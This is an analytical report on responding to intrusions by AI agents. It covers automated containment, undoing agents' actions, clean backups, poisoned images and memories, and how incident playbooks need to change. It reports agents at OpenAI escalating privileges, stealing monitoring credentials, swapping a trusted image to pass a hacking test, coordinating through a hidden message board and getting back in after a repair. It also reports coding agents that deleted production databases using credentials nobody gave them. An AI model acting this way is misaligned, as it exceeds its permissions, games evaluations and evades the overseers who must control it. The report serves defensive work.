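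The design sorts actions into three tiers. The system reads records automatically. It also takes reversible measures, such as quarantining an inbox, automatically once the second language model has checked the reasoning. It needs a person's approval to disconnect a host or shut down part of the network. Each proposed measure comes with a script that undoes it. The system first tries the measure on a simulated copy of the network to check whether it would cut off something every other machine relies on.

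The paper contradicts itself about the middle tier. Elsewhere it states that the system can't change any infrastructure until a person clicks to approve, so it isn't clear whether Sentinel-RL automates reversible measures or only recommends them.

In tests on eight days of the Los Alamos data, 91% of Sentinel-RL's attack verdicts were correct, and it found 87% of the red team's labelled events. This looks far better than Canale's result on data from the same laboratory, probably in part because Sentinel-RL assesses machines that an alarm has already flagged.

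The median time to a recommendation was 6.3 seconds. In the paper's summary, this figure includes human approval, but the breakdown includes no time for a person. The language model took 3.8 seconds to write its explanation, and the alarm took 2.3 seconds. The alarm's time mainly reflects the test's rate of ten logins a second, at which 25 logins took about that long to arrive.

None of the tests contained an intruder. The trained model could only choose one of four kinds of check or give a verdict, and the paper reports no results for the simulated network or the scripts that undo measures. So the evidence supports fast recommendations but doesn't yet show that acting on them automatically is safe.

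### What companies automate now

Under OpenAI's new rule, people still make the decision, but they must pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as those for crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page, which would cover nights and weekends.

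This rule makes sense for tests because pausing one costs little. If a needless pause costs $1,000 and waiting costs $400,000, the threshold is 0.25%. Monitoring is more expensive. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that it adds about a fifth to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes software that monitors agents built by customers and can stop a conversation without a person's approval. The software reviews actions while the agent continues, so the agent may finish a harmful step before the software stops it. OpenAI warns that the software can miss problems and flag legitimate work.

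Microsoft goes further and lets its security product, Defender, disable accounts and cut machines off from the network during an attack. Staff can undo either action. Microsoft gives exact times for a case at QNET, a direct-selling company, where malicious code was running on an employee's computer. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. Defender took 102 seconds to combine the alerts and choose isolation, 14 more to start isolating the computer and 12 to finish, for a total of 128 seconds.

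That is faster than most people could read the alert and act on it. A response that fast to the first use of a stolen cloud key would have cut off the Marimo intruder before it logged in to the next server. It would have needed a different measure, though, because Defender's automatic isolation currently covers only workstations. Microsoft also measured the time from the first alert. The user had opened the malicious file some time between 08:30 and 09:22, so the intruder had at least a minute before that alert and perhaps almost an hour. The example is also a single success reported by the company that sells the product.

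Microsoft says it acts automatically only at a precision of 99% or more, meaning that at least 99 of every 100 automatic actions are responses to real attacks. The figure comes from Microsoft's own classification of its production data. A 99% threshold would be right only if a needless interruption did 99 times as much harm as waiting. Microsoft has good reason to be this cautious, because it doesn't know how much harm either would do to each customer, and customers who suffer needless outages will turn the feature off. But for the server with an 11% threshold, Microsoft's 99% threshold leaves staff to handle many alerts that would justify immediate action.

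In Canale's simulation, human reviewers contained 32 attacks, in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took 8.9 minutes but stopped only 17. About two of its 16 actions a day were wrong, so it was right about 88% of the time, which would be good enough for either version of the invented server but not for Microsoft. The obvious approach is to use both, with people handling whatever the software leaves alone.

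Software that closes alerts also makes decisions without a person. Canale found that a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it reviewed but also dismissed 31 to 44% of the attacks. False explanations planted by the attacker made this worse. Canale therefore recommends sending the riskiest alerts straight to people rather than to the model.

Microsoft Defender can also act before an intruder uses a credential. Its predictive shielding feature restricts accounts whose passwords or keys were probably exposed on a compromised machine. This would suit cases where an agent copies credentials and uses them later, but it also interrupts people whose accounts nobody has misused yet.

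### AI defenders against AI attackers

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) used AI agents for both attack and defence. The attacker ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. The defender ran on the same model or on alias2-mini, a smaller one that a company can host itself. The defender had administrators' passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start. It could block traffic, stop programs, change passwords and isolate machines without asking anyone.

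| Network | Defender | Machines the attacker took over | Length of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 13 machines | None | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Company, 13 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| Company, 13 machines | alias2-mini | 11 | 4 h 45 min |
| Health provider and government agency, 15 machines | None | 16, including some outside the original 15 | About 48 h over five sessions |
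| Health provider and government agency, 15 machines | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 h 53 min |
| Health provider and government agency, 15 machines | alias2-mini | 0 | 4 h 39 min |

The clearest success was on the second network, where the Opus defender detected the attacker in 32 minutes and had blocked it everywhere after 48 minutes. The attacker tried to get back in for the remaining six hours but failed.

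This probably overstates how well the defender did. On the same network, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine, where they protected nothing. The attacker still failed, mostly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts. Each combination also had only one run with a defender.

On the company network, the Opus defender changed every user's password but left the factory password on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, found the defender's commands in the records, and read an administrator's new password from them. The alias2-mini defender noticed this attacker in about 20 minutes instead of two hours, but didn't change the passwords. Four hours in, it turned off password logins on its own machine before setting up a key, and permanently locked itself out.

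In smaller tests on networks of 6 and 30 machines, a single defender with full control of every machine reduced the attacker's success to zero. But on the 30-machine network, it did so by blocking traffic so broadly that no server was reachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted what the attacker captured but not whether the services still worked, which in effect set *C* to zero. Their experiments therefore show that AI defenders can sometimes stop an attacker, but not that a business could tolerate the disruption.

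Software also needs to check that its measures worked. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) lists among its mistakes the assumption that every defensive action succeeds. The simulated employees, who could turn machines on, became one of the biggest threats to the network, presumably because they restarted machines that the defenders had shut down. *Design and Evaluation of a Controlled Post-Alert Incident Orchestration and Response Subsystem* (2026) recommends recording an action's result separately from its approval, because a firewall error can stop an approved block from taking effect.

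### Outages, stolen powers and fast mistakes

An attacker might provoke the automatic response on purpose. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marcio Enriquez, a SANS Institute student, simulated attacks through several accounts on a test network with 18 users. Defender disabled all 18 accounts, including the domain administrator's, so nobody could manage the network.

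Defender was responding to behaviour that really did look like an attack, so a more accurate detector wouldn't have helped. The mistake was in *C*, because losing all the accounts stops the company, while losing one is only a nuisance. Enriquez argues that such software doesn't consistently account for the combined effect of its decisions.

An agent that wants more access gains little by locking everyone out, since it may lose its own accounts too, but a saboteur might gain a lot. Johannes Ullrich of SANS warns that attackers could delay the response by getting administrators' accounts disabled. A company can exempt accounts from automatic measures, although Microsoft advises against it because exempt accounts are less protected. Exempting one emergency administrator account seems a reasonable compromise if the company keeps that account's credentials offline and sets an alarm for any use.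 Microsoft declined to comment on the experiment and told CSO Online that customers should leave the feature on.

Even a correct response can confuse people. In a 2025 incident, Defender disabled an employee's account after a phishing attack and restricted logins on several devices. According to Enriquez, the analysts mistook these actions for an intruder spreading through the network and called in the company's security leadership.

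The responder's own credentials are another risk. Software that can disable any account or isolate any machine is a valuable target, and agents at OpenAI stole credentials for a monitoring tool in July. A company can limit the damage by letting the responder take access away but not grant it. An agent that stole those rights could cause an outage but couldn't make itself an administrator. A separate system should handle password changes, because whatever sets a new password also has it. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also puts a gateway between its agents and the cluster. When a person approves a command, the approval covers only that exact command and expires.

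Automation also repeats mistakes quickly. *SecODD* (2026), a proposal for defining the conditions under which a defensive system may act alone, works through an invented case. Software sees a server renaming files in bulk, which is typical of ransomware, and isolates it. In fact the company had approved a large data migration but hadn't told the software, and a service for customers goes down. *SecODD* suggests three fixes:

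- require two independent signs of ransomware
- stop automatic action when information about planned changes is missing
- suspend the software's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of critical machine.

Microsoft tests new detectors in an audit mode before releasing them widely, and its automatic isolation ends after a set time.

Capping the number of automatic measures per hour would limit the damage from a faulty rule or a provoked outage, but it would also slow the response to an agent that really had taken over hundreds of accounts. Once the software reaches the cap, it could switch to something milder, such as the security-key challenges that Valente and Zalewski propose. In their design, passing a challenge can also loosen existing restrictions, so a false alarm need not take much of a real administrator's time.

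## What can be undone after the agent has been stopped?

Stopping an agent doesn't reverse anything it has already done. Responders can restore some things exactly, such as a setting whose earlier value they know. They can only offset other actions. A refund returns the money, but the payment still happened, and a correction doesn't make people forget the first message. Nobody can take back a secret the agent has read or data it has copied out.

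### Sorting the agent's actions

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring something exactly:

- somebody recorded the earlier state in full
- whoever has to restore it already has the right to do so
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

These conditions were written for companies deciding which actions an agent may take without asking, but they also apply to an intruder's actions. After an intrusion, staff usually have the rights needed to undo the agent's changes. They are more likely to lack a record of the earlier state, because nobody saved a copy just before the agent made its change.

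| What the agent did | Can responders undo it? | What they do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed a firewall rule | Exactly | Restore the old rule | Effects of traffic that got through |
| Created an account | Exactly | Delete it | Whatever the account did |
| Altered a private file | Exactly, if an old version exists | Restore that version | Effects on anyone who used the altered file |
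| Deleted a database | Only as far as the copies allow | Restore a backup | Gaps since the backup |
| Encrypted files and lost the key | Only as far as the copies allow | Restore a backup | Gaps since the backup |
| Sent a message | No, only offset it | Send a correction | What readers believed or did |
| Made a payment | No, only offset it | Ask for a refund | Fees and delay |
| Published a malicious package | No, only offset it | Withdraw it and warn users | Machines that already installed it |
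| Read a password | No | Replace the password | Access gained before the replacement |
| Copied out customer records | No | Tell the customers | The copy |

Replacing a stolen password at least makes the agent's copy useless. Nothing similar works for a customer's medical history.

People can easily misjudge how reversible an action is. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools for AI agents into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 put the tool in a class that was harder to undo. This suggests that a company's first guesses may be too optimistic, though the review wasn't an independent check.

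### Four methods

A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database as it was at one moment. To restore one, responders first save the current state as evidence, then load the snapshot on an isolated machine, check it and switch users over. Restoring a snapshot is quick, but it also removes everything legitimate users did after the snapshot was taken.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files that a colleague had since edited. Restoring the whole file erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A merge, which tries to remove only the agent's edit, worked in the four cases where the two edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, it left the file for a person to sort out. They also tried a common command for undoing the latest saved change in Git, the usual software for tracking versions of code. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent,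 the command undid the colleague's change and kept the agent's.

Responders who rebuild a machine from a trusted image don't have to find every change the agent made. They wipe the machine, reinstall it from an image the agent could not have altered, reapply the approved settings and copy back only the data. This removes even programs that nobody has found. But the data can include a list of accounts, so restoring a database can put the agent's account back on the rebuilt machine.

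Many databases also keep a log of every change, which allows a more selective repair:

1. Load a backup from before the intrusion on an isolated machine.
2. Sort the later changes in the log into legitimate ones, the agent's and doubtful ones.
3. Apply the legitimate changes in their original order, with outgoing messages and payments switched off so that nothing happens twice.
4. Give the conflicts and the doubtful changes to a person.

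Suppose an agent raised a customer's credit limit from $1,000 to $5,000, and the customer then placed a real order for $3,000. Replaying the log without the agent's change makes the order invalid, and somebody has to decide whether to honour it. Telling the agent's changes apart from legitimate ones is also difficult if the agent used a legitimate program's credential, because the log attributes the agent's changes to that program.

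Compensating actions deal with effects outside the company's own systems. *POLAR* (2026) describes a research system called SagaLLM, which plans a counter-action for each step of a task in advance and runs the counter-actions in reverse order if the task fails. Order also matters when undoing an intrusion. If an agent added a fake supplier to the payment system and then paid it, staff should try to recall the payment before deleting the supplier's bank details.

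Cleaning up in the wrong order can destroy data that survived the attack. In one test task from *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an agent must remove leaked passwords from a code repository's history and recover coworkers' lost work. That work survives only in old versions that no current branch includes, and removing the passwords means discarding old versions, so an agent that removes the passwords first loses the work permanently.

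*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends preparing and testing a rollback procedure, and keeping the old settings, software versions and migration steps together. It also recommends identifying irreversible actions before an agent has the chance to take them. A company can do little about these actions once the agent is able to take them.

### Which backup is clean?

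The invented company backs up machine B at 02:00 every night. An agent breaks in at 22:00 on 3 March and by 22:12 has set up its own administrator account on B. It then does nothing visible until 15:00 on 9 March, when it encrypts the files on B.

The backup from that morning contains the account, and the agent still has the password. The backup looks clean because every file opens, a scan finds no malware, and the account looks like any other.

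| Backup | Does it contain the agent's account? | Work lost by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March, 02:00 | Yes | 13 hours |
| 4 March, 02:00 | Yes | 5 days 13 hours |
| 3 March, 02:00 | No | 6 days 13 hours |

Staff who date the intrusion from the first visible damage will choose the 9 March backup and let the agent back in. If they know that it began on 3 March, they can avoid losing six days of work by rebuilding B from a trusted image, then taking the customers' files from the 9 March backup and the list of accounts from 3 March. They would still have to check files that changed after the break-in, add back any legitimate new accounts and fix the flaw, which is in every backup.

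The oldest trace responders find shows only the latest date the intrusion could have begun, because earlier traces may have disappeared. On 5 July, responders at OpenAI found an unauthorised account on its package server, Artifactory. OpenAI later traced the first such accounts to 26 June and the first file an agent wrote there to 20 April. A backup from 4 July would therefore have contained the agents' accounts and plugins, and one from 25 June would have contained their messages. OpenAI built a new server rather than restoring a backup.

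Companies also delete old backups to save money. If intruders go unnoticed for a median of 14 days, as Mandiant reported for 2025, a company that keeps backups for 14 days will have none from before the break-in about half the time.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

Backups also have to survive the agent. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, though it wasn't an intruder.

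In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane explains that the agent had a login problem in a test environment and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found a token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, and the backups seemed to have been deleted along with the database.

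The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent the next day helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the rest.

Railway had restored the customer's data by 27 April. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer was "back up with all their data", and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also reports an apparently full recovery. Crane had believed that the backups were inside the deleted volume. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made them look unavailable, and Railway also keeps separate copies offsite for disasters. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy Railway used, but it must have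 been one that the agent had not destroyed with its token.

The incident did harm even though the old data was fully recovered. Rental companies had customers at the counter on Saturday morning and no record of their bookings. PocketOS presumably also had to merge the recovered database with everything people had entered into the three-month-old version over the weekend.

Railway already waited 48 hours before erasing volumes deleted through its website, but not those deleted through the route the agent used. It has since added the same delay there. Such a delay takes little work to add and makes an irreversible action reversible, as long as the agent's credential can't also cancel the delay.

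The provider saved the data in an earlier case too. Fortune (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev was using Anthropic's Claude Code to update a website when it destroyed the live system for an online course platform, including years of course data. According to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, AWS found a snapshot on its side and had restored the database, including one table of 1,943,200 rows, by about 22:00 on 27 February. Both companies were lucky that their provider had a copy they didn't know about. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a television producer who was apparently less lucky and lost months of work.

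### A trusted name with an agent's content

Rebuilding machines depends on having a trustworthy image, and at OpenAI an agent had tampered with one. Artifactory kept copies of container images as well as packages. From 9 July, an agent exploited a flaw to make Artifactory fetch an image that agents had put in someone else's account on an outside service, and store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image.

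The agent was trying to get OpenAI's system to start the agent's target from the false image. It could then have run commands on the target and completed its task without finding the intended flaw. OpenAI confirmed that the swap had worked but found no evidence that any workload had loaded or run the image.

If no machine ran the false image, the swap is easy to undo. Staff delete the false image, fix the flaw and fetch the real one again. If a machine did run it, they would have to treat that machine, and everything it could reach, as compromised.

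OpenAI doesn't describe how it checked. Responders can use the fact that each image has a digest, a long number computed from its contents. An agent can give a false image a trusted name, but the digest will be different. The check could go like this:

1. Work out the period during which the name pointed to the false image. At OpenAI this could have begun on 9 July, and the sandboxes lost access to Artifactory on 20 July.
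2. Record the digests of the false image and the real one.
3. Search the server's logs from that period for downloads of the false digest, and for requests for the trusted name.
4. Search the machines themselves. Container software normally records the digest of each image it holds, and the cluster's logs may show which image each container started from.
5. List the machines whose records are missing, and rebuild them if they could have requested the image.

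Artifactory's logs aren't enough by themselves, because agents could run commands on the server from 13 July and might have altered the logs. Records on other machines provide a separate check, but many of those machines were temporary sandboxes, which may have left few records. If records survive for 90% of the containers that started, a single use of the false image would have a 10% chance of going unnoticed.

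A company can prevent most of this by having its machines request images by digest instead of by name. A machine would then reject the false image because its contents wouldn't match the digest. Somebody has to update the digest whenever the image legitimately changes and keep the list of approved digests where agents can't edit it.

Responders need the same precaution during a rebuild. If they had reinstalled machines from the altered cache, they would have installed the agent's code too.

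### Memories, skills and shared notes

Agents can also leave behind information that changes what later agents do. Between tasks, many agents save memories or skills, which are reusable written procedures or small programs. In July, agents shared notes on a message board.

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, points out that most tests measure whether a defence blocks a harmful result. Such a test can't distinguish "a stopped event from a repaired cause". Suppose a support agent reads a planted document and saves a memory telling it to use a certain administrator's key whenever a login fails. If a filter blocks the agent from using the key, a test would count that as a success. But the memory is still there, and a later run may read it and try the key in a way that the filter misses.

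To repair the cause, staff have to find the memory and everything that agents derived from it, such as summaries, skills and copies in other agents' notes. They then have to let the agents work for a while and check that the instruction doesn't come back. Chen and colleagues found little evidence on how well anybody can do this. They also note that a recovery is harder to prove than an attack, because one successful path proves that an attack works, while proving a recovery requires checking every place where the bad information could become active again.

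The stolen signing key that later agents found and reused at OpenAI on 19 July was a leftover of this kind. Agents can also leave such things behind without malicious intent. OpenAI found that in training, agents sometimes wrote notes to shared systems as a memory aid or a test, and other agents found the notes and realised they could communicate in the same place.

Version control for memory would help. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's entire memory after every change and lets a user restore an earlier one by asking in ordinary language. Restoring a snapshot has the same drawback as restoring a whole disk, because the agent also loses anything useful it learned afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, found a way to roll anything back in only 27 of 435 works. It argues that developers must record which memories influenced each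 action when the agent takes it, because nobody can reliably work that out later.

Keeping the old version is also much safer than trying to recreate it. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) reports a test in which researchers changed an agent's instructions and then tried to restore its earlier behaviour. When they restored a saved copy of the old instructions, the agent behaved like the original, to within one task in 20. When they hid the old instructions and had a model write a correction, agreement with the original was about 0.16 lower, on a scale where repeated runs of the unchanged agent scored 0.95 to 0.98. The exact gap means little, because the test covered only three very similar corrections and used different tasks for the two methods.

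### Undo functions for agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the text the model is working from, from the agent's changes to the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the outside changes. Resetting the context therefore does not remove an account the agent has created.

AgentRewind, built by Zhuang and colleagues, restores both context and files. It saves a checkpoint each time the model makes a decision. An agent that gets stuck can choose an earlier checkpoint and continue from there, with a short note about what went wrong. On a test of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built themselves, AgentRewind raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 62.2% to 87.8%. The gain was smaller on an existing test, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

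They also took 50 runs that had already failed and continued each one with and without the undo function. The agents recovered in 30% of cases with it and 8% without. Restoring the files was essential. When the system restored only the context, the success rate on the 82 tasks fell to 43.9%, well below the rate with no undo function. Agents apparently do worse when the record of their mistakes is removed but the effects remain than when the record is kept.

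Changes outside the agent's own files are harder to undo, partly because connections fail. Suppose a script asks a bank for a refund and the bank pays it, but the confirmation gets lost. If the script tries again, the customer may get two refunds.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost, using 12 business tasks and two small open-weight models. Each of its 2,880 pairs of trials included one normal trial and one with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of the normal trials. When they completed the normal trial, they also succeeded in the matching lost-confirmation trial only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again carried out the action twice in 53.3% of trials.

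The usual remedy is to give each request a unique number so the server can ignore a repeat. This worked every time on the three tasks whose servers supported it, but the servers for the other nine didn't, so the overall rate of duplicates fell only to 45.4%. Current models would probably do better than the two small ones, although Sah and colleagues saw the same kind of gap in newer commercial models. Responders who automate refunds or corrections should have the script check whether the first attempt worked before trying again.

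None of these experiments involved an agent that was breaking into something. AgentRewind lets the agent decide when to go back, but responders would need to decide this themselves and keep the checkpoints out of the agent's reach. STRATUS, another system that *POLAR* describes, is closer to what responders need because a separate undo agent keeps the list of actions and reverses them. Responders would also need to check the note that AgentRewind gives the restored agent. The note helps an honest agent avoid repeating a mistake, but after an intrusion it could pass on a stolen password.

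*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) argues for building standard ways to reverse agents' actions, but warns that people may monitor their agents less carefully if they expect to be able to undo the damage. Relaxing monitoring for that reason would be a mistake with any agent that can read secrets, since no undo function can make a secret unread.

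## Do existing incident response playbooks still work?

Existing playbooks mostly still work, but many companies would have to carry them out much faster. Isolating machines, replacing credentials and rebuilding from clean images all worked against the July agents. Advice that depends on having time, such as watching an intruder quietly for days, works much less well. Many playbooks may also not cover an intruder that turns out to be an experiment run by the company itself or by someone else.

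### What the standard guidance advises

In April 2025, the US standards institute NIST replaced its 2012 guidance on incident response with a third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It explains that incidents used to be fairly rare and that responders usually finished within a day or two. A separate team could work through a cycle of preparation, detection, containment, recovery and review. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months.

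The new version therefore divides the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect are everyday work to prevent and prepare for incidents, while Detect, Respond and Recover are the response itself. Staff should also share lessons as soon as they learn them, often before recovery is over.

The revision contains much less practical detail, because Nelson and colleagues think that methods change too often for one document to keep up. For choosing how to contain an intruder, the old version is still more useful. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (2012) lists six things to consider:

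- the damage or theft that could follow
- the need to preserve evidence
- the services that have to stay available
- the time and resources the measure needs
- whether it would contain the intruder fully or only partly
- how long it has to last.

This list still works well against agents, although some of the answers change. For example, partial containment is less useful because an agent soon finds a way around it. The list's main omission is how fast the intruder is gaining access. Nelson and colleagues come closer to covering this by suggesting that responders set priorities partly by the stage an attack has reached, but an agent may go from an early stage to administrator access in ten minutes.

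### The stages of a response

| Stage | What carries over | What has to be faster | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Naming in advance who may disconnect a system | Approving a shutdown | Plans that cover only outside intruders |
| Detection | Combining logs from many systems | Paging somebody at night or at the weekend | Rating the severity of each event separately |
| Containment | Isolating machines and revoking credentials | Deciding to do so | Closing one route at a time |
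| Eradication | Replacing every credential the intruder could read | Replacing hundreds of them | Trusting the notes and code an agent leaves behind |
| Recovery | Rebuilding from clean images | Rebuilding many machines at once | Restarting the same agents with the same access |
| Review | Writing a timeline and finding the cause | Passing on lessons | Waiting until the incident is over |

It is hard to say how much faster agents are than human attackers. SANS, drawing on other organisations' research, puts AI attacks at about 47 times the speed of human benchmarks for privilege escalation and lateral movement. At that ratio, a step that takes a person an hour would take an agent about 77 seconds. The July agents were slower than that, so a company should treat the figure as a warning about what it may face.

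Nelson and colleagues accept that no company can write a procedure for everything. They recommend covering the most common incidents, plus a few jobs that staff may need to do urgently, such as redeploying the system that handles logins. A company that runs agents should also have procedures for replacing its signing keys and for halting every run of a given task.

Eradication may need the biggest change. Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial search can let an intrusion continue indefinitely on machines nobody has checked. But a thorough search is difficult when the evidence is misleading. Lee writes in the SANS article that Hugging Face rebuilt as much as it did because responders couldn't distinguish scattered code from the hacking test from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder. A company that can rebuild quickly doesn't have to make that distinction on every machine.

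The July record also shows why teams need to share lessons quickly. The 2012 guide recommends a meeting within several days of the end of a major incident. If OpenAI had held one after the alert of 27 June, the team that rebuilt Artifactory on 5 July might have known about the message board. But OpenAI would first have had to treat the alert as a major incident, and its timeline records that a security incident was opened on 5 July, but not on 27 June.

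### Watching first or cutting at once

The hardest conflict is over whether to act before knowing how far the intruder has got. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), a joint advisory with agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand, lists early blocks and early password resets among common mistakes. It gives several reasons:

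- The intruder probably has other credentials, and may be able to create or forge more.
- New addresses are cheap, so a block costs the intruder little, and the defenders lose sight of what it does next.
- An intruder that notices the response may hide its traces or do something worse, such as setting off ransomware.
- Hasty changes can destroy evidence, especially in a machine's memory.

The advisory recommends collecting evidence first, then acting without revealing the discovery. Staff should plan credential resets to cover every compromised account.

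Most of these reasons also apply to agents. The July agents had many credentials, forged new ones and used throwaway addresses. OpenAI's first repair illustrates the advisory's warning, because responders fixed what they had found and the agents were back online within two days.

The case for cutting at once is that the intruder may gain access faster than the responders can discover it. Suppose an intruder has 12 means of access that the responders don't know about. Each day the responders find *f* of them and the intruder gains *g* new ones. After *t* days, the number still unknown is:

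**12 + (g − f) × t**

Suppose responders watch an intruder who starts with 12 points of access they haven't found. If they find four a day and a human intruder gains one, they will have found everything after four days. If an agent gains six a day, they will have 20 left to find after four days, more than when they started. These figures are invented and real access grows unevenly, but watching can reveal all of an intruder's access only if responders find it faster than the intruder gains it.

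AI can help the responders too. SANS's *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, an account of a July 2026 panel discussion, reports that Hugging Face used AI to rebuild its timelines in about a day instead of three or four. If the responders in the example found 12 a day, they would catch up with the agent in two days. But that might be too slow. At Hugging Face, the agents took under 13 hours to get from their first command on a worker to administrator's rights and control of whole machines across several clusters.

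Keeping the response secret also gains defenders less time against an agent. A human intruder who loses access may realise that somebody is watching. The July agents failed thousands of times anyway, so they would have learned little from one more failure. Secrecy matters more if a person is directing the agent and reading its results.

Disconnecting a machine immediately can cause damage. The 2012 guide describes a malicious program that regularly contacts another machine and encrypts the disk when it gets no answer, which is what would happen after a disconnection. Pausing the whole virtual machine is safer where staff can do it, because that also stops the program.

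A company that knowingly leaves a compromised system running to watch an intruder may also be liable if the intruder uses the system to attack others. In 2012, NIST advised companies to monitor an intruder only after moving it into a sandbox. On 27 June, OpenAI left its agents running on a server they had compromised, apparently without adding any monitoring, so it took on this risk but learned little.

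Much of the conflict disappears if responders distinguish narrow measures from broad ones. The advisory's objections are strongest against narrow ones, such as blocking one address or resetting a few passwords. Cutting all outbound traffic from a cluster doesn't require a complete list of what the intruder holds. Hugging Face cut the agents' network access on 13 July, probably before it had such a list, and they don't seem to have got back in. Broad measures also disrupt legitimate work, so the choice should depend on the facts:

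| What responders should find out | Reason to watch a little longer | Reason to cut now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the intruder's access growing? | Nothing new for many hours | New credentials or machines within the last hour |
| What can it reach next? | Things that staff can restore | Private data, signing keys or other companies' systems |
| What can staff cut? | Only one address or account | Every route out of the affected systems |
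| What would they lose by cutting? | Evidence that exists nowhere else | Little, because the logs are already safe |

If the agent is the company's own, stopping it is usually better than continuing to watch it, because the transcript already contains most of what responders would learn by watching.

For an outside intruder, the advisory suggests reducing the privileges of affected accounts without locking them. For example, staff might quietly remove an account's right to create other accounts while they prepare to cut off access more broadly. They should also agree beforehand on what would make them stop watching, such as the intruder obtaining an administrator's credential.

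The US agency's announcement of the advisory (CISA, 2020) now carries a standard notice that archived content may not reflect current policy. The notice is a good reason not to treat the advice as a fixed rule, though it is not a retraction.

### Does a misbehaving agent count as an incident?

An AI agent's privilege escalation often counts as an incident under NIST's definition, which includes violations of a company's security or acceptable use policies, whether or not anybody intended harm. The definition also doesn't require the intruder to come from outside the company.

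The difficulty is recognising a violation when the test asks agents to hack. IANS recommends setting thresholds in advance for activity such as scanning, unauthorised access and persistence, and preparing steps to isolate the agent. In a hacking test, the thresholds should depend on the target, since an agent is expected to scan its assigned machine but not the package server.

OpenAI is expanding its plan for AI safety incidents with a separate protocol for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what a model's developers want. The proposed triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or runs, and getting around another company's security controls. OpenAI's agents had already done at least the first two by the end of May.

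A separate protocol makes sense because these cases need people who understand how models behave as well as people who understand networks. But it also means that some incidents will fall under two protocols. The July intrusion, for example, was both a security incident and a case of misaligned behaviour. Staff could easily lose an hour deciding which team should lead, so either team should be able to start the response before anyone decides who leads.

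### Who may stop an experiment?

Nelson and colleagues recommend that a company's policy name the roles that may disconnect or shut down systems. They add that senior leaders may keep the decision for high-impact measures, such as shutting down a critical service. Keeping that decision with leaders is reasonable for a bank's payment system, but waiting for a leader who is asleep could be disastrous if an agent is gaining more access every few minutes.

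The post-mortem that Lee co-wrote recommends that every agent have a named human owner and that authority to shut it down be granted in advance. Organisations also need to be able to carry out the shutdown. MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations in August to make sure they could still shut their agents down.

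Authority alone might not have helped on 27 June. OpenAI reports that the staff on call advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary, and doesn't report that they lacked permission to stop it. So the rules should also specify when staff are expected to stop a run.

Restarting an experiment should be harder than stopping it. A needless stop loses some research time, but OpenAI's restart on 7 July gave agents access again to a server with flaws that nobody had found. One person on call should be able to stop an experiment, but a restart should need agreement from both the researchers and the security team.

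### When the intruder is another company's test

Companies have long needed a way for outsiders to report attacks. Nelson and colleagues give the example of someone claiming that one of the company's systems is attacking theirs. An AI developer whose agents can reach the internet should have a contact who answers such calls at any hour and can stop an agent's run.

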